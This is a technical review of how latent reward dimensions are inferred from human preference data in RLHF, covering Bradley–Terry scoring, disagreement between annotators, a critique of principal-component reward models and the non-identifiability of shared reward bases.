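# Discovering latent reward dimensions in preference data without attribute labels

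## Preference data, reward models and latent dimensions

Companies that build chat assistants train them partly on human choices. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring each response, and the developer then trains the assistant to write higher-scoring responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a review by Sun and van der Schaar (2025), explains that it relies on choices because most people are better at picking the stronger of two answers than at writing a good one.

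Preference data record which response a person chose but not why. The person may have preferred it because it was shorter, kinder or more accurate. Research on latent reward dimensions tries to infer these separate considerations from many choices, without asking anyone to label the responses for them. Some researchers look for principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. Others fit a shared reward basis, a small set of reward functions weighted differently for each user, or train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a long vector of numbers as a few active features from a large dictionary.

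### From one choice to a reward score

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a record of which one a person chose. Suppose the prompt comes from someone who has just failed a driving test and wants to know what to do next. Response A is a friendly page of advice and response B is two friendly sentences. A user called Ana picks A.

To learn from Ana's pick, a computer needs the text as numbers. A language model reads the prompt x and the response y and produces a vector called the embedding, written e(x,y). In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal state at the last token, a vector of 4,096 unlabeled numbers. Suppose instead that the embedding has only two numbers, the first measuring length and the second warmth. Response A is then (2, 1) and response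 B is (0, 1).

A reward head is a vector w that turns an embedding into a single score, r(x,y) = w·e(x,y): multiply each number by its weight and add up the results. If Ana's weights are (1, 1), response A scores 3 and response B scores 1. The Bradley–Terry model converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Ana's gap is 2, so the probability that she picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. Only the gap matters. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so the data fix the scores only up to a constant shift, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*

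A practical reason to predict probabilities instead of certain winners is that people do not always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 comparisons again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden, and favoured the same response 68% of the time.

With a linear head, the gap in reward equals w·z, where the embedding difference z is the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Training adjusts w to maximize the average of log σ(w·z) over all the pairs. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, interpret this geometrically, treating each pair as a vector in embedding space and a preference as a direction with which the vectors tend to align.

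### How one score merges several considerations

Even one person's score doesn't show how much each dimension contributed to it. For example, Ana gives a score of 3 to both a long, mildly warm response at (2, 1) and a shorter, warmer one at (1, 2).

The loss gets worse with two more users. Ben likes warmth as much as Ana does but wants short answers, so his weights are (−1, 1). Chloe likes warmth and does not care about length, so hers are (0, 1). The table gives the probability that each person picks the first response in each of three pairs, and the average across all three people.

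| How the first response differs | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units longer, equally warm | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equally long, 2 units warmer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 unit longer, 1 unit warmer | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

A developer who pools these choices and fits one reward head gets weights close to Chloe's, (0, 1). The head predicts warmth correctly for everybody but treats length as irrelevant, although two of the three users care about it a good deal. No single head can reproduce the last column exactly, because the top two rows force the weights to be (0, 1), which predict 0.73 for the bottom row instead of 0.70. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that a mixture of people who each follow a Bradley–Terry model does not itself follow one. According to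 Pukdee and colleagues, the fit then returns the nearest available Bradley–Terry model, with more weight on the comparisons that occur more often in the data.

The nearest model can rank the response with the lowest average reward first. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader. One type strongly prefers long summaries (rewards of 0, 1 and 4 for short, medium and long), another strongly prefers short ones (4, 1, 0), and the third mildly prefers medium ones (0, 1, 0). Averaged over the types, short and long summaries earn 1.33 each and medium ones earn 1. Yet medium wins slightly more than half of its comparisons with either rival, so a reward model fitted to the pooled choices ranks it first. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already identified this rule as Borda count, a voting method that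 ranks each option by how often it beats the available alternatives, largely regardless of how strongly people feel.

### Three meanings of "dimension"

If a real embedding represents length and warmth at all, they are directions across thousands of numbers rather than single numbers, and researchers have to find them. A latent dimension is a direction, or a learned reward function, that a researcher infers from preference choices rather than attribute labels. The term covers three different things, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

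The word "dimension" can mean a way in which the responses vary. If half of the responses to the driving-test prompt used bullet points, bullet-point use would be a large dimension of the data even if Ana, Ben and Chloe were all indifferent to it. This variation depends on which models wrote the responses and under what instructions.

It can also mean what people on the whole prefer. The population direction is the part of the fitted reward that all users share, and in the example it is (0, 1), pure warmth. Real datasets differ in how much annotators favour verbosity. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scored how strongly annotators favoured various traits, with positive numbers for traits they liked. Verbosity scored 0.34 in MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in general arena data, where visitors to a website vote on pairs of models. Eldagla and colleagues found almost no effect of length in Community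 Alignment, where word count predicted the winner in 50.8% of 66,540 held-out pairs. A result that close to one half would fit a population of Chloes, who ignore length, and equal numbers of Anas and Bens equally well.

The remaining meaning of "latent dimension" is a direction along which people disagree. Eldagla and colleagues write each user's weights as a shared term plus that user's deviation from it. Ana's deviation is (1, 0), Ben's is (−1, 0) and Chloe's is zero, so they disagree only about length. A single reward head cannot represent this disagreement.

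Variation among responses limits the other two, since people can't express a preference for something none of the responses offer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries using responses hand-picked to reflect different values, such as religious tradition against secular reasoning, and found wide differences within every country. They then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. The models' English answers matched only 41% of the human preferences, and in 60–80% of cases four answers sampled from a model included none on the traditional side, or none that stressed economic and physical security. They also trained models towards each of these values using PRISM's prompts. Fine-tuning barely beat chance with the usual candidate responses, but reached win rates of roughly 70–90% when a model was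 instructed to write candidates that represented diverse values. An AI judge picked the winners in all of these runs, so the difference came from the candidates, not the annotators. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, build the same distinction into their method by reporting separately what a dataset can measure and what its annotators prefer.

### Choices with and without names attached

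Whether disagreement can be found depends on whether the dataset records who made each choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that when an anonymous crowd splits evenly on a pair of responses, the split is compatible with three situations: everyone chooses at random, half the people firmly prefer one response and half the other, or nobody has a preference but the form makes them choose. Collecting more anonymous forced choices does not help, because a researcher can recover only the crowd's overall lean on each pair from them, not the source of the disagreement.

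Asking the same people twice separates noise from lasting disagreement. In the length pair from the table, two answers from randomly drawn users differ 50% of the time, whereas two answers from the same user differ about 31% of the time (21% for Ana and for Ben, 50% for Chloe). Saravanan and colleagues show that this gap, here 19 percentage points, is exactly half the variance between people in their individual leanings. It would be zero if everyone answered by coin toss. Repeats cannot detect people who have no preference, so the form needs an option to abstain. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that such non-attitudes are a real part of annotation data, and that methods designed for diverse preferences do not apply to them.

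Exact repeats are rare, but linking different choices by the same person is a weaker substitute. Shirali and colleagues prove that no standard estimator can consistently recover the variation in reward between users from anonymous data, and that linking two choices per person is enough to overcome this limit. If Ana and Ben each judge the same ten prompts, the anonymous record may show an even split on length every time, while the identified record shows that one of them keeps choosing the longer answer and the other the shorter. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that extra assumptions about the population might allow some recovery without identifiers. Many datasets that record users are still close to anonymous in practice. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a January 2024 collection of 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average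 of fewer than three votes each.

Two public datasets do better, and most tests on real annotators use them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents PRISM, which contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, and links every rating to the participant's identifier and survey answers. Participants scored responses on a slider from 1 to 100, and researchers convert these scores into preference pairs. The designers steered many conversations towards personal values and controversial subjects.

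Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among responses written to differ from one another. A separate survey of values in the same five countries had 15,000 participants, a number that some later papers mistakenly give for Community Alignment.

The median annotator made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 Community Alignment prompts. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so two of them almost never judged the same pair, and a researcher has to use the embeddings to compare their tastes across different conversations. PRISM also instructed its models to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings, which left participants with different tastes in length little to disagree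 about.

### Why not simply ask?

The obvious alternative is to collect attribute labels, which score a response on a named quality. Even for a quality as plain as verbosity, this takes judgement. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) rate each response on a graded scale that starts at succinct, and they judge length against what the prompt calls for, so two responses with the same word count can get different ratings. Labelling every quality of interest across hundreds of thousands of responses would be expensive. Luo and colleagues give cost as one reason to work from choices alone. Another is that labels written by a language model, which are cheaper, can carry that model's biases. Movva and colleagues add that a list of attributes covers only what its compilers thought of, while feedback can change a model in ways that nobody anticipated.

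Without attribute labels, researchers need to check whether the recovered dimensions match attributes that people can name, and whether they support few-shot adaptation, meaning that a handful of comparisons from a new user, or in a new context, is enough to estimate the right weights while the dimensions stay fixed. A method can pass one check and fail the other. Suppose a method run on the three users returned the directions (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Weighted combinations of these directions can reproduce the preferences of Ana, Ben, Chloe and anyone else who cares about length and warmth, so adaptation would work even though neither direction is length or warmth. A method that returned only warmth would have found an attribute people can name, but it could not distinguish Ana from Ben.

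## What principal components of preference pairs measure

Decomposed Reward Models are the simplest way to get many candidate dimensions out of preference pairs, since they need neither attribute labels nor user identifiers. They use the principal components of the embedding differences, which describe how the responses in a dataset differ from one another. People's choices have very little influence on these components, so the mathematics doesn't support the argument by Luo and colleagues, who introduced the method in February 2025, that the components are natural directions of preference. The components can still predict preferences well, probably because of the embeddings they come from.

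### How Decomposed Reward Models work

The method starts with a language model or reward model with fixed parameters. Luo and colleagues ran such models on about 550,000 preference pairs, some judged by people and others by GPT models, and computed the embedding difference z for each pair.

The next step is to compute the covariance matrix Σ of these differences. When the differences average to zero, Σ is the average of zzᵀ over all pairs, where zzᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is zᵢzⱼ. For z = (3, 1), the rows of zzᵀ are (9, 3) and (3, 1). The variance of the differences along any direction v of length 1 is vᵀΣv.

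An eigenvector v of Σ is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, so Σv = sv. Its eigenvalue s is the variance along v. The principal components are the eigenvectors ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest. Gemma-2B represents a response with 2,048 numbers, so it yields 2,048 components, while Llama-3.1-8B yields 4,096.

Each component v then serves as a reward head that scores a response by v·e(x,y). If v is an eigenvector then so is −v, and the covariance matrix doesn't determine which to use. A component that tracks length could reward long answers or short ones, so Luo and colleagues use both signs. In their experiments they kept 50 components and their negatives, and set the weights of these 100 heads from a handful of labelled comparisons.

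They also note that any linear reward head is a weighted sum of the full set of components. This is equally true of any 2,048 perpendicular directions in the same space, including random ones. Principal components would be special if the first 50 contained most of what people care about, but that requires a link between variance and preference.

### The argument from Bradley–Terry training

Luo and colleagues look for this link in the way a reward head learns. Their objective is

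J(w) = E[log σ(w·z)] − λ‖w‖²,

where E is the average over pairs and λ is a positive number that penalizes large weights. At the best w the gradient is zero:

E[(1 − σ(w·z)) z] − 2λw = 0.

When w·z is small, the curve 1 − σ(t) is close to a straight line, which they write as ½ + ct. They also assume that the differences average to zero, so the ½ contributes nothing. What remains is cΣw = 2λw, or

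Σw = (2λ/c) w.

This has the form of an eigenvector equation, and they conclude that under certain conditions the learned preference direction lines up with an eigenvector of Σ.

The problem is the constant c, which they leave unspecified. The logistic function has slope ¼ at zero, so 1 − σ(t) ≈ ½ − t/4 and c is −¼. The equation becomes Σw = −8λw. An eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is a variance and can't be negative, so no eigenvector satisfies this equation. The only solution is w = 0, a reward head that gives every response the same score.

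A better approximation would not help. Because log σ is concave, spreading its inputs around zero can only lower its average. If the differences between winners and losers average to zero, every head other than w = 0 does no better than a coin toss on the Bradley–Terry objective, and the penalty makes it strictly worse, so a linear head has nothing left to learn.

More charitably, we can keep the length of w fixed at 1, as Luo and colleagues do when they first state the problem. This rules out w = 0, and every eigenvector is then a stationary point (a peak, trough or saddle) of the approximate objective. But for small w·z that objective is roughly −log 2 minus one eighth of the variance along w, so the best head is the component with the least variance and the worst is the first principal component.

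The natural repair is to stop assuming that the differences average to zero. Write μ for the mean of z, the average winner minus the average loser, and let Σ stand from here on for the average of zzᵀ without subtracting the mean. The same straight-line approximation now gives ½μ − ¼Σw − 2λw = 0, and therefore

w = 2(Σ + 8λI)⁻¹μ,

where I is the identity matrix. This is an eigenvector of Σ only if μ happens to be one.

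Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, the weight is 2/(s + 8λ) times the mean difference in that direction, so for a given mean difference, more variance means a smaller weight. For example, if the responses in a dataset differ hugely in length, even a weak preference for length will produce a large average gap between winners and losers, and dividing that gap by the variance recovers the weak preference. With a very strong penalty, the variance hardly affects the weights, and w points roughly along μ.

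Luo and colleagues call the relationship "approximate rather than exact" and point out that principal component analysis is unsupervised while preference learning is not. But the derivation doesn't establish even an approximate relationship.

### What happens when winner and loser swap

Components computed from Σ contain no information about which responses people chose. If an annotator had picked the other response in a pair, the difference z would become −z, but (−z)(−z)ᵀ = zzᵀ, so the pair's contribution to Σ would stay the same. Replacing every choice in the dataset with a coin toss would therefore give exactly the same matrix.

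Most software subtracts the mean first, which makes the components depend on which responses people chose. Luo and colleagues used the default settings of the Python library scikit-learn, whose principal component analysis centres the data without rescaling it, according to its user guide. The centred covariance is Σ − μμᵀ, so the variance along a direction v falls by (v·μ)². This reduction is largest along directions in which winners consistently differ from losers, so the directions of qualities that people agree on more tend to rank lower.

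Researchers who steer language models use the same algebra on purpose. Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal state as it writes, to push it towards some behaviour. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, includes a procedure called Center PCA, which subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members. This gives z/2 and −z/2, so the first component is the same whichever member is labelled positive. Center PCA uses the labels only afterwards, to decide which way the component should point.

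Since the choices don't determine Σ, it depends on the responses. *From Weights to Words* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which two options are drawn independently from the same collection. The covariance of the difference between their embeddings is then exactly twice the covariance of a single option's embedding, so a researcher could compute the components without showing anyone a pair. The paper uses principal components as an upper limit on the variance that any set of the same number of directions could capture. This use is sound because it makes no claim about what people prefer. In real preference pairs, both responses answer the same prompt, so whatever the prompt contributes equally to both embeddings cancels, leaving only variation between the responses.

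### A worked example with length and warmth

This example uses the two-number embeddings of length and warmth again. In every pair, one response is 3 units longer than the other, and annotators pick the longer one half the time. One response is also 1 unit warmer, and annotators pick the warmer one in 90% of pairs. Length and warmth vary independently. The length entry of z is therefore +3 in half the pairs and −3 in the other half, and the warmth entry is +1 in 90% of pairs and −1 in the other 10%.

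| Direction | Average squared difference (share) | Variance after centring (share) | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 (90%) | 9 (96%) | 50% |
| Warmth | 1 (10%) | 0.36 (4%) | 90% |

The first principal component is length, which does not predict these choices. The mean difference is (0, 0.8), so the Bradley–Terry direction is entirely warmth. Centring makes this worse because it removes 0.8² = 0.64 of the variance in warmth and none of the variance in length. If people had always picked the warmer response, the centred variance of warmth would have been zero.

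Warmth is still a principal component here, the second of two, so a researcher who kept both would lose nothing. With thousands of directions, however, a method that keeps only the first 50 may discard a quality that people care about if it varies little between responses.

The even split on length could again come from a group of Chloes or from an equal mix of Anas and Bens, and Σ is the same in both cases. The first component would help a model adapt to individual Anas and Bens, but among Chloes it would be noise.

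According to Sun and van der Schaar's review, the first head in a Decomposed Reward Model aligns with the majority preference. The construction doesn't guarantee that, as the example shows.

### What the variance does tell a researcher

The matrix Σ does have a place in preference learning. In February 2026, Pukdee and colleagues separated the information in a set of preference pairs into the comparison distribution, which records how often two responses are compared, and the probability that each response wins when they are. Σ depends only on the comparison distribution.

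They prove that this matrix limits how accurately a linear reward head can learn. Their measure, the connectivity degree, is the smallest ratio of training-pair variance to test-pair variance in any direction. Their bound on the estimation error grows as this ratio shrinks. If the test pairs differ in warmth but the training pairs hardly do, the head will poorly estimate how much warmth matters.

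They checked this by training linear heads on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and testing them all on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. A head trained on SHP reached 78.4% accuracy, against 74.8% for one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, whose comparisons centre on safety. SHP's connectivity was about 18 times that of PKU-SafeRLHF, although its typical gap in reward between two responses was smaller. The head trained on UltraFeedback was the most accurate, at 82.2%, and UltraFeedback had lower connectivity than SHP but larger gaps in reward. Variance in the training pairs seems to affect accuracy, but evidently doesn't fully explain it.

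So a high-variance direction is one whose weight we can estimate precisely from the data, but that weight may be anything, including zero. In the length and warmth example, the standard error of the length weight is a third of that of the warmth weight, and the data show that the population as a whole has no preference about length.

### Why the components may still predict choices

In practice, the first component does much better than the example suggests. In Luo and colleagues' tests, its overall benchmark accuracy came within about two percentage points of a trained reward head's. There are two plausible explanations for why the direction of greatest variance would also track preference.

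One factor is the choice of dataset. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) used short scenarios that crowdworkers had ranked by pleasantness, such as biting into a sour apple and biting into a laundry detergent pod. They embedded the scenarios with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and computed principal components. The first component picked the more pleasant scenario in 73.9% of test pairs, almost matching the 74.6% of BERT-large, an older language model, fine-tuned on the whole training set. For this result, they used the labels only to learn which end of the component was pleasant and where to put the threshold. Components of paired differences did slightly better on average than components of single scenarios, but the researchers had low confidence in that finding.

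Freire and colleagues' method is the main precursor of Decomposed Reward Models. They explain that it works because the scenarios came from a dataset built to isolate wellbeing, so selecting the data was itself a form of supervision. When responses differ mainly in the quality that people are judging, the largest component will probably track that quality, but responses in general chat data may differ mainly in other ways.

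The other candidate is the embedding model. Two of the three models that Luo and colleagues decomposed were already reward models. They don't specify the Gemma-2B checkpoint, but the two obvious possibilities both come from the Hugging Face account Ray2333. Ray2333 describes one as a Gemma-2B model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same dataset that Luo and colleagues later decomposed. The model card for the other, *GRM Gemma 2B sftreg*, lists the same training set. In either case, people's choices had probably shaped the embeddings before Luo and colleagues computed the components.

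When a whole network trains on preference pairs, each step pushes the winner's embedding along the reward head w and the loser's embedding the opposite way. This tends to stretch the embedding differences along w, and principal component analysis is sensitive to stretching. Suppose training multiplied the warmth entry in the example by some factor. Warmth would overtake length as the first component once the factor passed 3 without centring, or 5 with centring, as in scikit-learn. A Bradley–Terry head without a penalty would predict the same choices whatever the factor, since it could shrink its warmth weight to compensate.

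This explanation is an inference that Luo and colleagues did not test. One of their results loosely fits it. When they decomposed gemma-2-9b-it, a chat model rather than a reward model, it adapted less well than the much smaller Gemma-2B reward model on one of their two benchmarks. But the models differ in other ways too, and the chat model's components were still useful. A cleaner test would compare the components of one network before and after reward training. Another test would randomly shuffle winners and losers before the decomposition. If the scores barely changed, the method's success would not depend on the choices in the decomposed dataset.

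Embeddings with no preference training may give worse results. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) models a person's opinion on a topic as a small subspace of an ordinary text embedding, with wording and other nuisance variation filling the rest. The paper's hard cases are triplets: a statement, a second that takes the same side in different words, and a third that takes the opposite side in nearly the same words. Cosine similarity, which weights all dimensions equally, places the opposing statement closer to the first. Wording could easily dominate the principal components of such embeddings.

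### Directions that do depend on the choices

No published critique seems to address Decomposed Reward Models directly, and the closest comes from research on steering. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared the mean difference μ with the first principal component of the differences as steering vectors for a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They tested seven behaviours with multiple-choice questions, and the mean difference was more accurate on all of them. Its accuracy was 90% for refusal, against 64% for the first component. The figures were 90% and 68% for corrigibility (accepting correction), and 62% and 56% for wealth-seeking. In their plot of the corrigibility data, the positive and negative examples differed in a direction nearly perpendicular to the first component.

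Im and Li also prove that the mean difference is the optimal steering vector. Their criterion is the average squared distance between each shifted negative example and its positive partner. The mean minimizes this almost by definition, so the experiments are the stronger evidence. In an extreme case they describe, every positive example differs from its partner by the same vector. The mean recovers that vector exactly, but the differences have no variance, so there is no first principal component.

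These findings apply only partly to Decomposed Reward Models. A steering vector is a single direction, but a Decomposed Reward Model keeps 50 directions and weights them using labelled comparisons, so a poor first component affects it less.

Another option is independent component analysis, which rescales the data to equal variance in every direction and then looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. In the length and warmth example, the rescaling would remove the basis for ranking length first. In general, the directions it finds need not be perpendicular in the original embedding. It has apparently not been tried on preference pairs. It would not fully solve the problem either, because common versions score each direction with an even function of the data, such as the fourth power. Unless the data are centred, swapping winner and loser leaves that score unchanged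 too.

The mean difference does depend on the choices, but it is one vector no matter how many pairs go into it. Getting several directions requires several means, for instance one per user. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each judge many pairs like those in the example. Ana's mean points towards long answers, Ben's points towards short ones, and Chloe's has no length part. The first principal component of these three means is length again, but now because Ana and Ben disagree about it. If all three users judged as Chloe does, their means would differ only by sampling noise, and no component would reflect a difference in their preferences.

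## Shared reward bases and the limits on recovering their axes

Taking a mean difference for each user gives several directions, but estimating 4,096 separate weights takes far more comparisons than most users make. A shared reward basis assumes that everyone's reward is a weighted mix of the same few reward functions. Researchers estimate those functions from all users' comparisons together, so each user adds only a few weights. The comparisons can identify people's rewards but not the functions that make them up, because infinitely many sets of functions predict every choice equally well. Calling one of the functions "length" or "warmth" requires a further assumption about people, and different methods make different assumptions.

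### From collaborative ranking to language models

The model comes from collaborative ranking, which predicts what one person will like from other people's comparisons. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a table of rewards with a row for each user and a column for each item. Each user compares only a few items, so most of the table is unknown. The usual remedy is to assume the table has low rank, meaning every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows.

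The example of Ana, Ben and Chloe shows how this helps. For each of the same three pairs of responses as before, the table below gives the difference between each person's rewards for the two responses.

| | 2 units longer | 2 units warmer | 1 unit longer, 1 unit warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Chloe's row is the average of Ana's and Ben's, so two rows are enough to build all three. If Chloe had never judged the third pair, her first two entries would place her halfway between Ana and Ben, and the missing entry would have to be 1. Real data contain choices instead of reward gaps. A choice is only a noisy indication of whether the gap is positive or negative, so the same inference takes many more observations.

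With language models the table becomes impossibly wide. An item is now a prompt with a response, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens with a limit of 2,048 tokens already allows 32,000 to the power of 2,048 texts. Bose and colleagues therefore compute the rewards from the embedding:

r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)·V w_u

The probability of a recorded choice is σ(z·V w_u), where z is the embedding difference as before, V is a matrix whose K columns are reward heads, and w_u holds user u's K weights. For 200 users and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, a separate reward head for each user would need 819,200 numbers in total, while a shared basis with eight columns needs 34,368, including the users' weights.

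V and the weights multiply each other, so fitting them together can end in a poor local optimum. Adding a new user is much easier because V stays fixed, leaving only a logistic regression with K inputs, which has no poor local optima.

In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust the weight matrices inside the reward model. Each user's adjustment is a shared matrix times a personal one. The embedding can therefore differ between users, whereas the equation above gives all users the same embedding.

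### Three ways to fit the basis

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) note in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that two other groups proposed the same architecture at about the same time, under the names LoRe and PReF. These methods and the later Reward Basis Decomposition differ mainly in which weights they allow and how they keep the fit stable.

LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. Bose and colleagues take embeddings from an existing reward model and fit V and all the weights together by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss. They average the loss within each user first, so a user with 20 comparisons counts as much as one with 200. They choose the number of columns in V, between 2 and 50, by validation accuracy. For a new user, they fit only the weights, under the same constraints.

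PReF, introduced in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), arranges people's choices in a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. It then applies singular value decomposition, which approximates the matrix by a sum of a few simple tables, each made by multiplying a list of user numbers by a list of pair numbers. The user numbers provide initial estimates of the weights, and the pair numbers provide initial estimates of the gaps in reward. A network then learns to predict those gaps from the text. Finally, PReF trains the network and the weights together to maximize the likelihood of the choices. Unlike the matrix Σ behind Decomposed Reward Models, PReF's matrix depends on which responses people chose.

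Shenfeld and colleagues found that random starting values made the results vary more from run to run. They also found that either the weights or the reward functions tended to grow very large, so they added a penalty on the squared weights. This penalty doesn't determine the scale, because halving every weight and doubling every reward function leaves the predictions unchanged and cuts the penalty to a quarter, and the objective doesn't limit how many times this can be repeated. In practice, training for only 500 or 1,000 steps probably keeps the weights and reward functions at a reasonable scale.

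Reward Basis Decomposition allows weights of either sign. Eldagla and colleagues write them as w_u = w̄ + δ_u, so that V w̄ is the population direction and V δ_u is the user deviation. They minimize the average Bradley–Terry loss over all pairs, which gives more influence to users with more data, plus two penalties:

λ_pop ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ × (average over users of ‖V δ_u‖²)

The choices alone can't determine the split, because adding a vector to w̄ and subtracting it from every δ_u changes no prediction. The penalties determine it. For any set of user directions, the population direction that minimizes the total penalty is their plain average multiplied by λ_δ/(λ_pop + λ_δ). Eldagla and colleagues settled on λ_pop = 0.01 and λ_δ = 10, which makes the multiplier 0.999. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the result is almost exactly (0, 1), as before. If λ_δ were zero, the minimizing population direction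 would also be zero, and the deviations would contain everything, including what all users share.

### Ideal points, encoded users and cyclic preferences

Two earlier methods, PAL and VPL, were already circulating in 2024. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives each user an ideal point, a mixture of a few prototype points, and scores a response by how close it is to that point after a learned transformation. Without the transformation, the score is −‖e − a_u‖² = −‖e‖² + 2e·a_u − ‖a_u‖², where e is the response's embedding and a_u is the ideal point. The last term is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels. The first term is a function common to all users, and the middle term uses a shared basis whose columns are twice the prototypes. The common term lets PAL represent someone who prefers medium-length answers, which a weight on length cannot do. VPL, introduced in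 *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024), has no basis. An encoder network turns a user's labelled comparisons into a vector, and a second network computes the reward from that vector and the response. A new user requires no fitting, only several comparisons as input to the encoder. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps this design but varies the vector's influence on the reward according to how clear the user's preferences are.

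All of these models assign each response a score for each user, so no single user can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the General Preference Model, which drops the score. In its smallest version, each response is a point (a₁, a₂) in a plane, and the log-odds that A beats B are a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the points as having length 1, so they lie on a circle and the log-odds are the sine of the angle from A to B. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.70. Points of the form (reward, 1) give the Bradley–Terry model instead, and with enough such planes the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates the cyclic part from the part that a score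 can explain. However, a cycle in pooled data need not mean that anyone's preferences are cyclic. If three equally common types of user rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A. A model with user weights would represent that cycle as disagreement between users, while a General Preference Model without user identifiers would fit it as a property of the responses. The General Preference Model's coordinates are also no more meaningful than other latent dimensions, because rotating all the points by the same angle doesn't change its predictions.

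### Why the columns have no fixed meaning

The same freedom exists in every shared basis, and the proof takes one line. Let R be any invertible K × K matrix. Replace V by VR, and replace each user's weights w_u by R⁻¹w_u. Then

(VR)(R⁻¹w_u) = V(RR⁻¹)w_u = V w_u.

Every user still gives every response the same reward, so the probability of every choice is unchanged. More data can't distinguish the two bases, whether it comes from the same users or new ones. Shenfeld et al. and Eldagla et al. both state this result. With eight columns, R has 64 entries that a researcher could set almost freely.

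Here are three bases for Ana, Ben and Chloe. Each basis has two columns, written as (length, warmth).

| | Columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Columns (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | Columns (2, 1) and (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's weights | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Ben's weights | −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| Chloe's weights | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Cosine of first column with length | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

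In the second basis, for instance, Chloe's reward is half of (1, 1) plus half of (−1, 1), which is (0, 1), the same as in the first. But her weight on the first column is zero in the first basis and one half in the second. Barreto and colleagues suggest reading each learned function as a criterion that people use, and each weight as how much a person values it. Chloe would then either ignore the first criterion or give it half her weight, depending on a choice of basis that the data don't constrain. The last row shows that the cosine between a column and a concept vector is equally arbitrary. Eldagla and colleagues observe that a suitable R can give it any value.

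The choices do determine each user's complete direction, V w_u, and the set of directions that the columns can produce together. Even this requires users who differ enough. If every user were like Chloe, the data would determine only warmth, and the second column could be anything.

Comparing fitted vectors by cosine can also mislead when responses hardly vary in some directions of the embedding. Eldagla and colleagues randomly split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The two vectors had a cosine of only 0.37, yet their scores on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and their accuracies on the second half's pairs were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Cosine weights all 4,096 directions equally, but a direction in which responses barely differ has little effect on anyone's score, so the fit can give it almost any weight.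 Two studies could therefore report vectors that look quite different but score responses in nearly the same way.

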